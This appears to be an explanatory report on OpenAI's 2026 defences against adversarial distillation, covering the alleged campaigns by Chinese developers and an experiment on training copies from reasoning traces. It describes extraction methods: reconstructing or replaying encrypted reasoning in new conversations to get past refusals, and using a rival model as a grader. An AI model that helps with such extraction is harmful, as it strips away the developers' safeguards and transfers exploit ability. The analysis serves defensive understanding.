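# OpenAI's defences against adversarial distillation

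## What is distillation, and when is it adversarial?

On 20 November 2026 OpenAI published *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which describes how it tries to keep other developers from training rival models on its own models' outputs. The document explains why OpenAI treats such copying as a safety problem, reports an experiment on what a copying model gains from the full text of another model's reasoning, and describes defences against single requests and campaigns spread over many accounts. It also gives test results, discusses national security and offers advice to other developers. According to Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026), attempts to recover the reasoning behind an earlier request succeeded on average 54 per cent of the time in OpenAI's internal tests of GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 per cent of the time against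 the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Teacher and student

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student acquires some of the same abilities. Developers have long used it for compression, because a small model that learns to imitate a large one can keep much of its skill and costs much less to run. In the classic form, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns, at each point in a text, to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. After "The driver parked the", a teacher might give "car" 60 per cent, "truck" 30 per cent and "carrot" almost zero. These probabilities contain more information about meaning than the single word "car".

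Outsiders rarely get those probabilities now. Many providers used to return them through the API, the interface through which a developer's software sends requests to a model, but have since restricted them because of the risk of extraction, as Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, point out. That leaves the text. With language models, distillation therefore usually takes the form of supervised fine-tuning, which is further training in which a model learns to reproduce given example texts. The developer of the student collects prompts, sends them to the teacher, stores the replies and trains the student on the pairs. The training lowers a quantity called the loss:

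L = −Σ log p(next token | prompt, earlier tokens)

The sum runs over the tokens of the teacher's reply, and p is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. A token the student was certain of adds nothing. With natural logarithms, a token given a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and one given 0.01 adds 4.6. Training then adjusts the student's parameters slightly to make the teacher's tokens more probable, and the tokens to which the student gave the lowest probability influence the adjustment most.

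An example with invented numbers shows why the length and kind of text matter so much. Suppose the teacher solves a hard problem and returns a five-token answer. The student sees only the problem and gives each token a probability of 0.2, so the loss is 5 × 1.61, or about 8. Now suppose the teacher also returns the 2,000 tokens of working it wrote before the answer. Most of these are easy to predict because they restate the problem or finish a sentence in an obvious way. If the student gives 1,800 of them a probability of 0.95, together they add about 92 to the loss. The other 200 mark the places where the teacher picks a method, notices a mistake or tries another route, and at a probability of 0.2 each they add about 322. The loss on the working is about 414, some fifty times the loss on the answer alone, even though the student could already predict 90% of the working well.

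The working also makes the answer easier to predict. After reading those steps, the student may give each of the five answer tokens a probability of 0.9, for a total loss of about 0.5. Learning to write such working also lets the student approach a new problem in small steps, instead of having to go straight from question to result like a student trained on bare answers.

The working is valuable because its hard-to-predict tokens record choices that come up again in other problems. A page of random letters would also produce an enormous loss, but it would teach nothing useful. Libon and colleagues likewise call the working an especially rich training signal, because the student learns how to break a problem down as well as what to answer.

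### Why OpenAI hides the reasoning, and then hands it out encrypted

The working in the example is a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the full text a model writes while working on a problem, before its answer. It can contain things the answer leaves out, such as an approach the model tried and dropped. OpenAI shows users a reasoning summary instead of the trace. The summary is a shortened account that a model generates from the trace.

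Fear of copying is one reason to show users a summary instead of the raw reasoning trace. Libon and colleagues add that summaries also cut waiting time, and that a raw trace can repeat confidential instructions or private details in the model's context. A summary is less useful for training a copy because it is shorter, so the loss has fewer terms, and because it tends to omit the most instructive part, such as the actual checks behind a statement that the model checked the unusual cases. Honest users lose the same material. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, note that full traces help people follow, verify and learn from a model's work. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for those tokens and need them to see when an automated process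 is going wrong.

The blog post *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* describes how OpenAI's server sends API developers' applications the full reasoning trace in encrypted form, so the developers cannot read it. A model remembers nothing between requests, so it has to be given the conversation so far each time. Many tasks run over a long series of requests in which, for example, the model asks for a file, the developer's software fetches it, and the model carries on. Without its earlier reasoning, the model would have to work out again why it wanted the file, which takes extra time and money and sometimes lowers the quality of its work. OpenAI can keep the trace on its own servers, but some business customers do not allow it to retain their data. So the developer's software stores the encrypted block and returns it with the next request, and OpenAI decrypts it for the model.

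OpenAI calls the traces that it withholds or encrypts "protected reasoning". Sending encrypted traces to customers puts some of OpenAI's most valuable training material on other people's computers. Customers have no key, but they can send the encrypted block back to a model that can read it. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI's report of 30 September 2026, describes an abuse of this kind. The operators manipulated exchanges with the model so that it reproduced the reasoning, without breaking the encryption or getting into a database.

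### Permission

Leading AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers, according to *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The think tank CNAS (2026) gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. OpenAI offers distillation as a service within its API, according to *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), a paper on one of the technical defences. Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accept that the technique is legitimate and useful in research, even in their warning about Chinese copying, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

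The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, counts distillation as authorised when it happens inside one company or when an open model's licence allows it (*Issue Brief*, 2026). The open models used as teachers are often Chinese. According to the essay *The distillation panic*, Nvidia distilled its latest Nemotron models in large part from Chinese open-weight models.

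Adversarial distillation is distillation without the permission of the teacher model's developer. OpenAI's September report defines it as the "systematic and unauthorized use of one model's outputs or reasoning" to train, copy or improve a second model. The November document seems to describe it slightly differently. According to the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), OpenAI objects in that document to people who use another company's outputs without permission to build a model of similar ability and then release it without comparable safeguards.

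The September wording plainly covers a company that copies without permission but then adds strong safeguards of its own, while the November wording, at least in the newspaper's paraphrase, may not. The September version is easier to apply because OpenAI knows what it has permitted but cannot know, while the requests are coming in, what safeguards the finished student model will have. The missing safeguards are better understood as OpenAI's reason for caring about the practice than as part of the definition.

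Other organisations include more in their descriptions of adversarial distillation. Anthropic uses the terms "illicit distillation" and "distillation attacks", and its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes the attacks as covert, industrial-scale campaigns. The Frontier Model Forum says only that adversarial distillation "often" involves covert access and "often" breaks a developer's terms. Secrecy and high volume are thus typical of the cases that companies report, but OpenAI's definition strictly requires neither, unless "systematic" implies volume.

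In written testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Helen Toner (2026) said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all judged that the campaigns they had detected breached their terms of service, because their purpose was to train directly competing models. She called this a contractual violation, which is much less serious than theft.

### What distillation is not

Distillation is different from stealing a model's weights, though public debate often confuses the two. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and together with the program that runs them they make up the model. Someone who steals the weights has the teacher itself and can run it the same day. A distiller sends requests through the same interface as any customer, perhaps under a false name, and never obtains the weights. The result is a different model that resembles the teacher mainly in the areas the requests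 covered.

One form of distillation does need the weights. In what an explainer by the advocacy group ARI calls white-box distillation, a developer with complete access to the teacher's parameters aligns the student's internal representations with the teacher's. An outsider could do this to a closed model only after stealing it, so the theft would be the main concern. OpenAI's document is about black-box distillation, which uses only the teacher's outputs.

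Distillation also differs from jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce something its safety training should make it refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. Most distillation doesn't require that. Anthropic's February account gives an approximate version of a prompt it had seen repeatedly, in which the user asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and to back its insights with complete reasoning. Many businesses might send such a prompt, but it became evidence of an attack when variations arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

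Adversarial distillation overlaps with jailbreaking when a copier wants protected reasoning. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for that reasoning, so the copier has to get round the refusal much as a jailbreaker would. But the copier's questions can be entirely harmless, and a single success is of little use because the copier needs enough of them to make a training set.

### Two hard cases

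Suppose a university group writing a research paper trains a small model on a few thousand OpenAI model answers that somebody else has published. This scale is realistic, since Libon and colleagues trained a student model of about 3 billion parameters on an open-weight teacher's responses to 5,231 school mathematics problems.

Read literally, OpenAI's September definition might cover the university, which is using one model's outputs to train another without OpenAI's agreement. But the group has sent OpenAI no requests and may never have accepted its terms, so it is hard to say what authorisation it lacked. The word "systematic" does little to settle the question, because any training set is systematic in some sense. If the word refers to scale, a few thousand answers are very few compared with the 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, that Anthropic attributed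 to three Chinese companies.

Established practice gives no clear answer either. *The distillation panic*, whose author works on the Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, says that distillation from closed APIs has always been a grey area and that Olmo itself learned from a mix of open and closed models. Purpose is probably the best guide. OpenAI's revised usage rules, as 日本時事新聞 summarises them, target work towards a model that would replace OpenAI's, which a small model for a paper on school mathematics would not do. On that reading, the university has not broken the rules. Its position would be less certain if it had collected the answers itself through the API and then released a general-purpose assistant.

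The other case is less innocent than the first, although it initially looks more so. A company trains a model on its own material and uses a rival's model only to grade the output. The training set contains no text by the rival's model, so the loss given earlier has no teacher tokens to sum over, but the grades still shape the student. The company's model can write ten solutions to a problem, the rival's model can pick the best, and the company can fine-tune on that one. The company can also use the grade directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of showing it texts to imitate. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, far less than a trace, but a company can buy many verdicts, and each one applies to something its own model has just tried.

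OpenAI counts a model's judgements of answers among the outputs a student model can learn from, so using those judgements to improve another model without permission falls within its definition. If the attribution in Anthropic's February report is right, DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model by having it grade work against set criteria, in a campaign of over 150,000 exchanges. The Frontier Model Forum describes a variant in which the copier also asks the grader to explain its whole method of assessment, and so obtains reasoning along with the score.

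Distillation through grading is hard to recognise because researchers and software companies use models as automatic graders every day to test their own products. The Forum concedes that every method on its list has benign uses. Hiding the reasoning trace is little help, because the grade is in the visible answer. To stop a company that wants only grades, OpenAI has to work out who is asking for them and how they will be used.

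## Which extraction campaigns came before OpenAI's announcement?

OpenAI published its November document near the end of a year in which American AI companies and officials accused a series of Chinese developers of copying American models. OpenAI made two of those accusations, against DeepSeek in February and against people linked to Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, in September. Some accusers disclosed much more than others about why they named a company, but outsiders can check very little of what they disclosed.

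### The February memo on DeepSeek

Microsoft's security researchers noticed as early as 2024 that people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek, a company based in Hangzhou, were extracting large volumes of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy. After DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled it from OpenAI's models. OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon afterwards, according to a Bloomberg article carried by the Taipei Times (2026).

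In a public memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on what OpenAI and other American laboratories had developed, and of using new, disguised methods to get past OpenAI's defences. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, adds that OpenAI said the copying had continued through the past year, while DeepSeek was reportedly preparing another major model.

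A Reuters report carried by The News quotes the memo's two most specific claims. OpenAI said it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees developing ways around its access restrictions, including third-party routers that hide where a request comes from. It also said it knew that DeepSeek employees had written code to automatically collect American models' outputs for distillation.

If true, the second claim is good evidence of intent, since writing software to harvest a rival's outputs is rarely unintentional. It is weaker evidence of how much DeepSeek took, or of which model it trained on the material. Neither quotation includes a number of requests or explains how OpenAI connected the accounts with the employees. OpenAI was even vaguer about the others it accused. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that the memo also covered other Chinese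 model providers and university laboratories, whose use of OpenAI's models would be "highly beneficial" to anyone building a competitor by distillation, a description that would also fit a great deal of ordinary heavy use.

The memo was partly lobbying, which may explain its lack of forensic detail. Mahmood, a policy analyst who later testified before the same committee, cites it under a title that ends "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI", and OpenAI also used it to warn about China's new electricity capacity. In the same week, Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests against its Gemini models, whereas OpenAI gave no figure. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, Google blamed companies and researchers seeking a competitive edge but, unlike OpenAI, did not single one out.

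### Anthropic's three cases

On 23 February, Anthropic named three companies and attributed a total of over 16 million exchanges to them, each consisting of a request to Claude and the reply. The exchanges were split very unevenly among the three.

| Company | Exchanges | What the requests sought | Anthropic's grounds for naming the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning on many kinds of task, grading, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions | Shared payment methods and synchronised traffic; request metadata that led to specific researchers |
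| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Multi-step reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, control of a computer, vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and the coordination of tools | Request metadata, signs in the infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

DeepSeek had dominated the debate until then, but it was responsible for about 1% of the exchanges, and MiniMax for nearly four fifths. These counts are a poor guide to what each company gained, though. In some requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. This reconstruction may differ from what the model actually did, but a student model can still learn from it. Anthropic says Moonshot took a similar approach later in its campaign, trying to extract and reconstruct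 Claude's reasoning traces.

Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions. The most persuasive evidence is the metadata, the information that travels with a request, such as the network address it came from, though Anthropic did not specify which items it relied on. A request that leads to a particular researcher at a particular company is much stronger evidence than shared payment methods, which would prove little alone. Chinese developers often reach Claude through resellers, and one reseller's card may pay for the requests of many unrelated customers. In one case Anthropic found a reseller's network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with distillation requests mixed with other people's traffic.

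The MiniMax case is stronger still because Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also try new models but seldom switch in such a coordinated way.

Anthropic published the categories of its evidence but not the records, so readers have to trust its description of them. Evidence that a company's staff sent the requests also does not prove that the company trained a model on the replies, though the inference is a small one. Anthropic bases it on the volume, repetitive structure and narrow focus of the prompts.

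### Alibaba, Kimi K3 and the White House

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported on 23 April that the US government had taken up the accusation. It also reported that Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as companies get better at detecting distillation.

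Anthropic says the largest campaign yet had begun the day before. In late June it accused Alibaba, the developer of the Qwen models, of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) gives the dates as 22 April to 5 June, and CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports 28.8 million interactions through 25,000 fraudulent accounts. That is more than all three February cases together. It averages about 640,000 interactions a day, but only about 26 per account, which a busy programmer could easily match. Piyush Sharma, who runs the security company Tuskira, told CyberScoop that with such a volume "the goal was clearly replication". The volume does make the purpose fairly clear, but it has no bearing on whether Alibaba was the customer.

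In mid-July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, then the world's largest open-weight model. On 22 July Kratsios wrote on X that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop it, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Fable was Anthropic's leading public model. In the quoted statement, Kratsios did not identify the source of the information, which could have been an intelligence source or Anthropic itself.

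### The September advisory

On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI published the government's case in detail. They named six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to Anthropic's original three, and wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They described distillation as the "critical core" of how the companies develop models.

The agencies listed the American models that each of six companies had allegedly copied. They named OpenAI models for every company except MiniMax. Moonshot allegedly used data from GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3. StepFun allegedly used several versions of GPT-5 to improve its Step 4 model's coding. The agencies wrote that Z.AI had taken billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data by mid-2026.

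The dates are among the few details in the advisory that an outsider can check, and some of them are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied a list of models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. Both came out after the period given and months after R1. The most likely explanation is careless drafting. DeepSeek kept releasing new versions of V3 in the second half of 2025, and the agencies may have run several periods together.

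The list for Moonshot also contains an odd entry, gpt-oss-20b, which is an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence. Learning from that model's outputs would count as authorised distillation under the Frontier Model Forum's definition, so it doesn't seem to belong in a catalogue of malicious copying.

It is also unclear how much of the advisory is independent of what the companies had already published. The agencies repeat the story of MiniMax switching to a new Claude model within 24 hours, and according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), they rely on industry disclosures for the size of the reseller networks. On these points, the advisory and Anthropic's post amount to one piece of evidence. But the agencies also describe StepFun organising its access around pools of employees' accounts,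 central systems that choose the cheapest route to each American model, and methods for testing whether a provider has tampered with its answers. These details would be hard to gather from a provider's logs, so the agencies have probably seen something of the operations from the inside or talked to someone who has.

The agencies write that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, for its own software development. Such use breaks Anthropic's regional restrictions, but it is not necessarily distillation. Some of the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax, nearly all of them about coding and tools, could therefore have come from engineers who wanted help with their code. Their share is unlikely to be large, because Anthropic described the traffic as distinct from normal use.

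The agencies said only that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that this is an inference, offered without direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated anything. Awareness is also a fairly weak claim, because newspapers had been reporting the accusations since February.

### The July campaign against OpenAI

The operation OpenAI disclosed on 30 September was smaller but had a more valuable target, the protected reasoning. According to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI first saw low-level activity on 1 July. The activity grew gradually until 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI counted 16,000 requests from 4,000 users that fitted the same extraction pattern. By 28 July the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000, and OpenAI said it "fully disrupted" the campaign that day.

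The operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and got the model to write it out in readable form. OpenAI called the method novel. Outside researchers reported a similar weakness to the company in August, and OpenAI believes that other developers' models have it too. OpenAI shared information about the incident with the Frontier Model Forum and changed its system so that encrypted reasoning could no longer be read in a different conversation.

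The figures count attempts, so they include every request that fitted the pattern, whether it produced a full reasoning trace, a fragment, a refusal or invented text that only looked like reasoning. They also do not show whether anyone used the results to train a model.

Even counting every attempt, the numbers are far smaller than Anthropic's. The 4,000 users sent an average of four requests each over the two days. If all 15,000 users had sent four, they would have made 60,000 requests, about a tenth of what Anthropic attributed to Alibaba on an average day. But traces are more useful for training than ordinary replies, and Libon and colleagues trained their small student model on only a few thousand responses. Even a modest success rate could therefore have yielded a usable training set, though hardly enough to reproduce everything a leading model can do.

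The low number of requests per user has two possible explanations. An operator who wanted to stay hidden would spread requests across many accounts so that none stood out, and could add thousands in a few days by buying them from a reseller. But a trick passed from person to person would produce much the same pattern, with a fast-growing number of users each trying it a few times. OpenAI described the campaign as coordinated but also said it was unclear whether all the activity was related. Both explanations are probably partly right, with an organised group at the centre and others around it who had learned of the method.

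### Moonshot and the "core cluster"

OpenAI tied only a "core cluster" of the activity to people connected with Moonshot and did not identify the other operators. The 16,000 requests and 15,000 users therefore should not all be attributed to Moonshot, and Johnson does not report how many belonged to the cluster. Johnson's article also describes the people in the cluster in two ways, as "associated with" Moonshot and as working on its behalf. The first description could cover an employee acting alone or a contractor who sells data to several laboratories, while the second implies that the company wanted the work done.

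Johnson notes that OpenAI's post cites no technical evidence or reasoning for the attribution. When he asked for more, the company declined "for security reasons". The concern is reasonable, because operators who learn which traces gave them away will remove them next time. But OpenAI could have disclosed at least as much as Anthropic, which faced the same risk in February and still explained that its case against Moonshot rested on metadata matching the profiles of senior staff.

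Moonshot's reported record makes the accusation plausible. Anthropic had reported Moonshot's attempts to reconstruct Claude's reasoning months before OpenAI saw anything similar, and the White House and the three agencies had accused the company of copying Claude Fable 5. These accusations are not fully independent, for the reasons given above, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in the matter because Moonshot offers good models cheaply or free. People working for Moonshot more likely than not took part in the July campaign. Nobody outside OpenAI and Moonshot can currently judge how large a part they played or who instructed them.

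Kimi K3 had already been out for about a week when the requests peaked on 24 and 25 July, so whatever the operators obtained on those days cannot have been used to train that model. It could only have helped to train a later one.

### The replies

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory on 9 September, the day after it appeared. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the ministry said that the accusations had no basis in fact or law, and that distillation is a widely used and neutral technique. The point about distillation would hold even if the companies had done what the agencies described, but it doesn't address the agencies' complaint, which is about fraudulent accounts, evaded restrictions and broken terms of use.

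DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the February memo. Moonshot did not respond to CyberScoop in July before the site published its article on the White House's accusation, and when Johnson contacted the company again about OpenAI's disclosure in September, he had no answer to publish. Their silence is weak evidence either way, because a company that had done what its accusers described would have reason to keep quiet, but so might an innocent company that didn't want to argue with the American government through the press.

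OpenAI's November document added that its bans reached tens of thousands of accounts in some weeks. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), told readers to expect another large wave of bans. By early December, OpenAI did not appear to have publicly described any further disruption or identified the other operators from July.

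## Why does OpenAI treat copying as a safety risk?

OpenAI's November document describes the dangers of copying before its defences. A model that can find flaws in software can help attackers as well as the people who repair it, and a model that assists biologists could also assist someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen. OpenAI trains its models to refuse the harmful versions of such requests, but according to 日本時事新聞's summary of the document, a model that copies only the abilities will not necessarily refuse them.

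The argument rests on four claims:

1. A student that learns from exact reasoning traces gains more of the teacher's ability than one that learns from the summaries users can see.
2. Ability learned from defensive work also serves attack.
3. The teacher's safeguards do not pass to the student along with the ability.
4. The developers who copy then release their models with weaker safeguards.

OpenAI ran an experiment that bears on the claims about ability. Most of the evidence on safeguards comes from other organisations.

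### The experiment

The teacher was an "Astra-class" model, presumably one about as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity ability under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for rating dangerous abilities. With the right tools, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

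OpenAI had the teacher do programming tasks and defensive security work. It then trained two students from the same base model, one on the teacher's exact traces and the other on the reasoning summaries. Both students then went through light reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Because they started from the same model, a difference between them should come from whether they learned from traces or summaries.

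OpenAI tested the students on two benchmarks. One of them, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), measures how far a model can get in turning a known flaw into an attack. It uses 41 bugs in V8, the program that runs web pages' code in Chrome and several other browsers. The model receives the flawed source code, a short description and the patch that fixed the bug, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. The benchmark divides the work into 16 graded steps: two for reaching the faulty code, three for making the program misbehave, nine for gaining increasingly wide access to its memory, and two for taking control of it. Automatic checks verify each step, so a model gets no credit for merely claiming that an attack worked.

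The other benchmark, *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026), covers an earlier stage of the work, in which the model has to trigger a flaw but doesn't have to take control of anything. It contains 344 real vulnerabilities in V8, in Firefox's equivalent, SpiderMonkey, and in the Linux kernel. The model has to study a code base of millions of lines and write an input that triggers the flaw. The grading system runs that input on the flawed, repaired and latest versions of the code, and a language model judges whether the result comes from the flaw in question.

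OpenAI also varied the inference budget, the amount of text a model may produce while it works on a task. The largest budget was about 520,000 weighted tokens. The scores in the table come from 日本時事新聞.

| Training stage and budget | Benchmark | Exact traces | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning, largest budget | ExploitBench | 20.3% | 13.9% |
| Before reinforcement learning, largest budget | SEC-bench Pro | 13.3% | 1.5% |
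| After reinforcement learning, largest budget | ExploitBench | 36.0% | 26.2% |
| After reinforcement learning, largest budget | SEC-bench Pro | 38.4% | 30.6% |
| After reinforcement learning, about 16,000 tokens | ExploitBench | 13.6% | 18.0% |

The student trained on exact traces did better on both tests at the largest budget, but worse on ExploitBench at about 16,000 tokens. This is probably because exact traces teach a student to reason at length. Trying several routes and checking each one helps when the budget is large, but with a small budget the student can run out of tokens before it has an exploit. Going from the small budget to the large one raised the exact-trace student's score by 22.4 points and the summary student's by only 8.2. The weaker result at 16,000 tokens is not very reassuring, because whoever runs a copied model decides how long it may work, and an attacker with a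 valuable target would have little reason to stop there.

Neither student came close to the teacher. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 85.4% on SEC-bench Pro, according to OpenAI's launch figures, reproduced on the blog of Penligent, a security vendor. If the teacher in the experiment performed about as well as Astra, the better student reached just over a third of the teacher's score on ExploitBench and a little under half on SEC-bench Pro.

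The danger of a student that scores 36% on ExploitBench depends on what the percentage counts, which 日本時事新聞 does not specify. If it counts complete exploits, the student took control in about 15 of the 41 cases and would be a serious tool for attackers. Lee and Brumley recorded 18, not far above that, for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, then a restricted model and by far the strongest they tested. If it counts graded steps equally, the student would mostly crash browsers, since a model that triggered every bug and got no further would already score 5 out of 16, or 31%.

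Chance may also account for some of the differences. Suppose that each score is simply the share of tasks solved, with one attempt per task. The standard error of the difference between two students, which measures how much chance alone typically moves it, is then

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two scores and n is the number of tasks. For the final ExploitBench scores, with 41 tasks, this comes to about 10 points, as large as the gap itself. For SEC-bench Pro, with 344 tasks, it comes to 3.6 points, and the gap is 7.8. The calculation is pessimistic, because both students faced the same tasks and OpenAI may have averaged several runs or given partial credit. Even so, SEC-bench Pro gives the better evidence that exact traces helped, and the reversal on ExploitBench, at 4.4 points, could be partly luck.

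An experiment with one base model and one training recipe can show that exact traces sometimes transfer more ability than summaries, but not how large the difference would be for a Chinese developer with its own base model and much heavier reinforcement learning. A stronger base model might already reason at length and gain little from the traces, or it might follow subtler steps in them and gain more. OpenAI is still testing other student models and procedures, according to 日本時事新聞, and Anthropic has reported a similar experiment.

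### How much a student learns from summaries

Neither 日本時事新聞 nor Webindia123 gives the base model's score before distillation, so readers can compare the two students with each other but can't tell how much of either one's performance came from the teacher.

On SEC-bench Pro, the student with summaries scored 1.5%, or about 5 of the 344 tasks, before reinforcement learning. The base model must also have scored close to zero unless the summaries damaged it, so the student had learned almost nothing that this test measures from the summaries alone. After light reinforcement learning, the same student scored 30.6%. The summaries may have given it something that became useful only with reinforcement learning, or the base model might have reached most of that score through reinforcement learning alone. A third student, given the reinforcement learning but none of the teacher's work, would have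 helped to separate these explanations.

In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) report an experiment at the AI company CTGT that used a control of this kind. They trained one version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on financial reasoning by the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash, and another on its own work after giving it hints about its mistakes. The self-taught version did as well as the other in every repetition. If they had compared the DeepSeek-trained version only with the original model, they would have credited DeepSeek's model with an improvement that needed no outside teacher. Exploiting a browser is probably much harder to learn alone than financial reasoning, so Astra's work may well have contributed more. But the reported scores don't show how much of the 30.6% came from it.

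Reinforcement learning also made more difference than the choice between summaries and exact traces. It added 12.3 points to the summary student's score on ExploitBench and 29.1 on SEC-bench Pro, while the exact-trace student finished 9.8 and 7.8 points ahead of the summary student. On both tests, the summary student scored higher after reinforcement learning than the exact-trace student had before it. A company that obtains only summaries can therefore still do well if it has enough computing power and enough problems with checkable answers.

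At the end, the summary student had 73% of the other student's score on ExploitBench and 80% on SEC-bench Pro. A copier might narrow the gap further by reconstructing the missing reasoning, as Anthropic says DeepSeek and Moonshot tried to do with Claude. OpenAI concluded that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of ability. The results support that conclusion, but not the stronger claim that hiding the reasoning prevents the transfer entirely.

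### From defence to attack

The student models learned from programming and defensive security work, and ExploitBench then measured their offensive skills. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's explanation for the result is that large numbers of complete traces teach skills beyond the original tasks, even when those tasks were all permitted.

This is plausible because fixing a flaw properly and exploiting it both start with working out which inputs reach it and what happens in memory when they do. ExploitBench makes the connection explicit by giving the model the patch and asking for the exploit.

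OpenAI does more than refuse dangerous requests because answers to permitted ones may also help a copier. After GPT-6 Astra developed exploits in tests, including two for previously unknown flaws, OpenAI limited the model to code review and patching, according to The Hacker News' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests* (2026). Astra should therefore refuse to write a working exploit but still help customers review code. If the reasoning behind a review can also build skill in attack, a copier can collect useful training material without asking for anything forbidden.

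The experiment doesn't show which part of the teacher's work produced the advantage. OpenAI mixed programming with security tasks, so ordinary programming might have been enough. If so, the concern would extend to much of what customers use these models for, and guarding security work alone would not address it.

The students' ExploitBench scores may also overstate their general skill, because all 41 bugs are public and Lee and Brumley have published transcripts of public models' attempts on them. If the teacher was trained on this material, it could have passed on facts about particular V8 bugs as well as general skill. In the launch figures that Penligent reproduces, Astra scored 39.0% on an internal version of ExploitBench labelled "June–August 2026", against 100% on the public one. The label suggests newer bugs, though the internal version may also be harder for other reasons. The students'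 scores might fall just as steeply on bugs that nobody had yet written about.

SEC-bench Pro gives weaker evidence for this part of the argument than for the value of traces. A better score helps defenders as directly as attackers, because security researchers also need an input that triggers a flaw when they report it to the software's owner. The experiment did not cover biology, so it offers no direct evidence for OpenAI's concern about pathogens, which depends on the same reasoning.

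### Do the safeguards come along?

A student model learns from the text in its training set, and the copier decides what goes in. CNAS notes that the copier can target specific skills by choosing which prompts to send and how many. If the copier sends only programming problems, the answers that come back will include no refusals of harmful requests for the student to imitate.

Some of Astra's protection does not appear in its answers. OpenAI monitors all sessions in which Astra uses tools for outside customers, looking for misaligned behaviour. It has also trained the model to be more cautious with users the company has flagged as possibly high-risk. The monitoring and flagging depend on OpenAI's own systems, which a company does not get by training another model on Astra's answers.

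The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* claims that models copying a teacher's coding skills learn little, if any, of its safety training, but it offers no experiment to support this. Yu and colleagues came closer to testing the claim, although they studied political censorship instead of safety.

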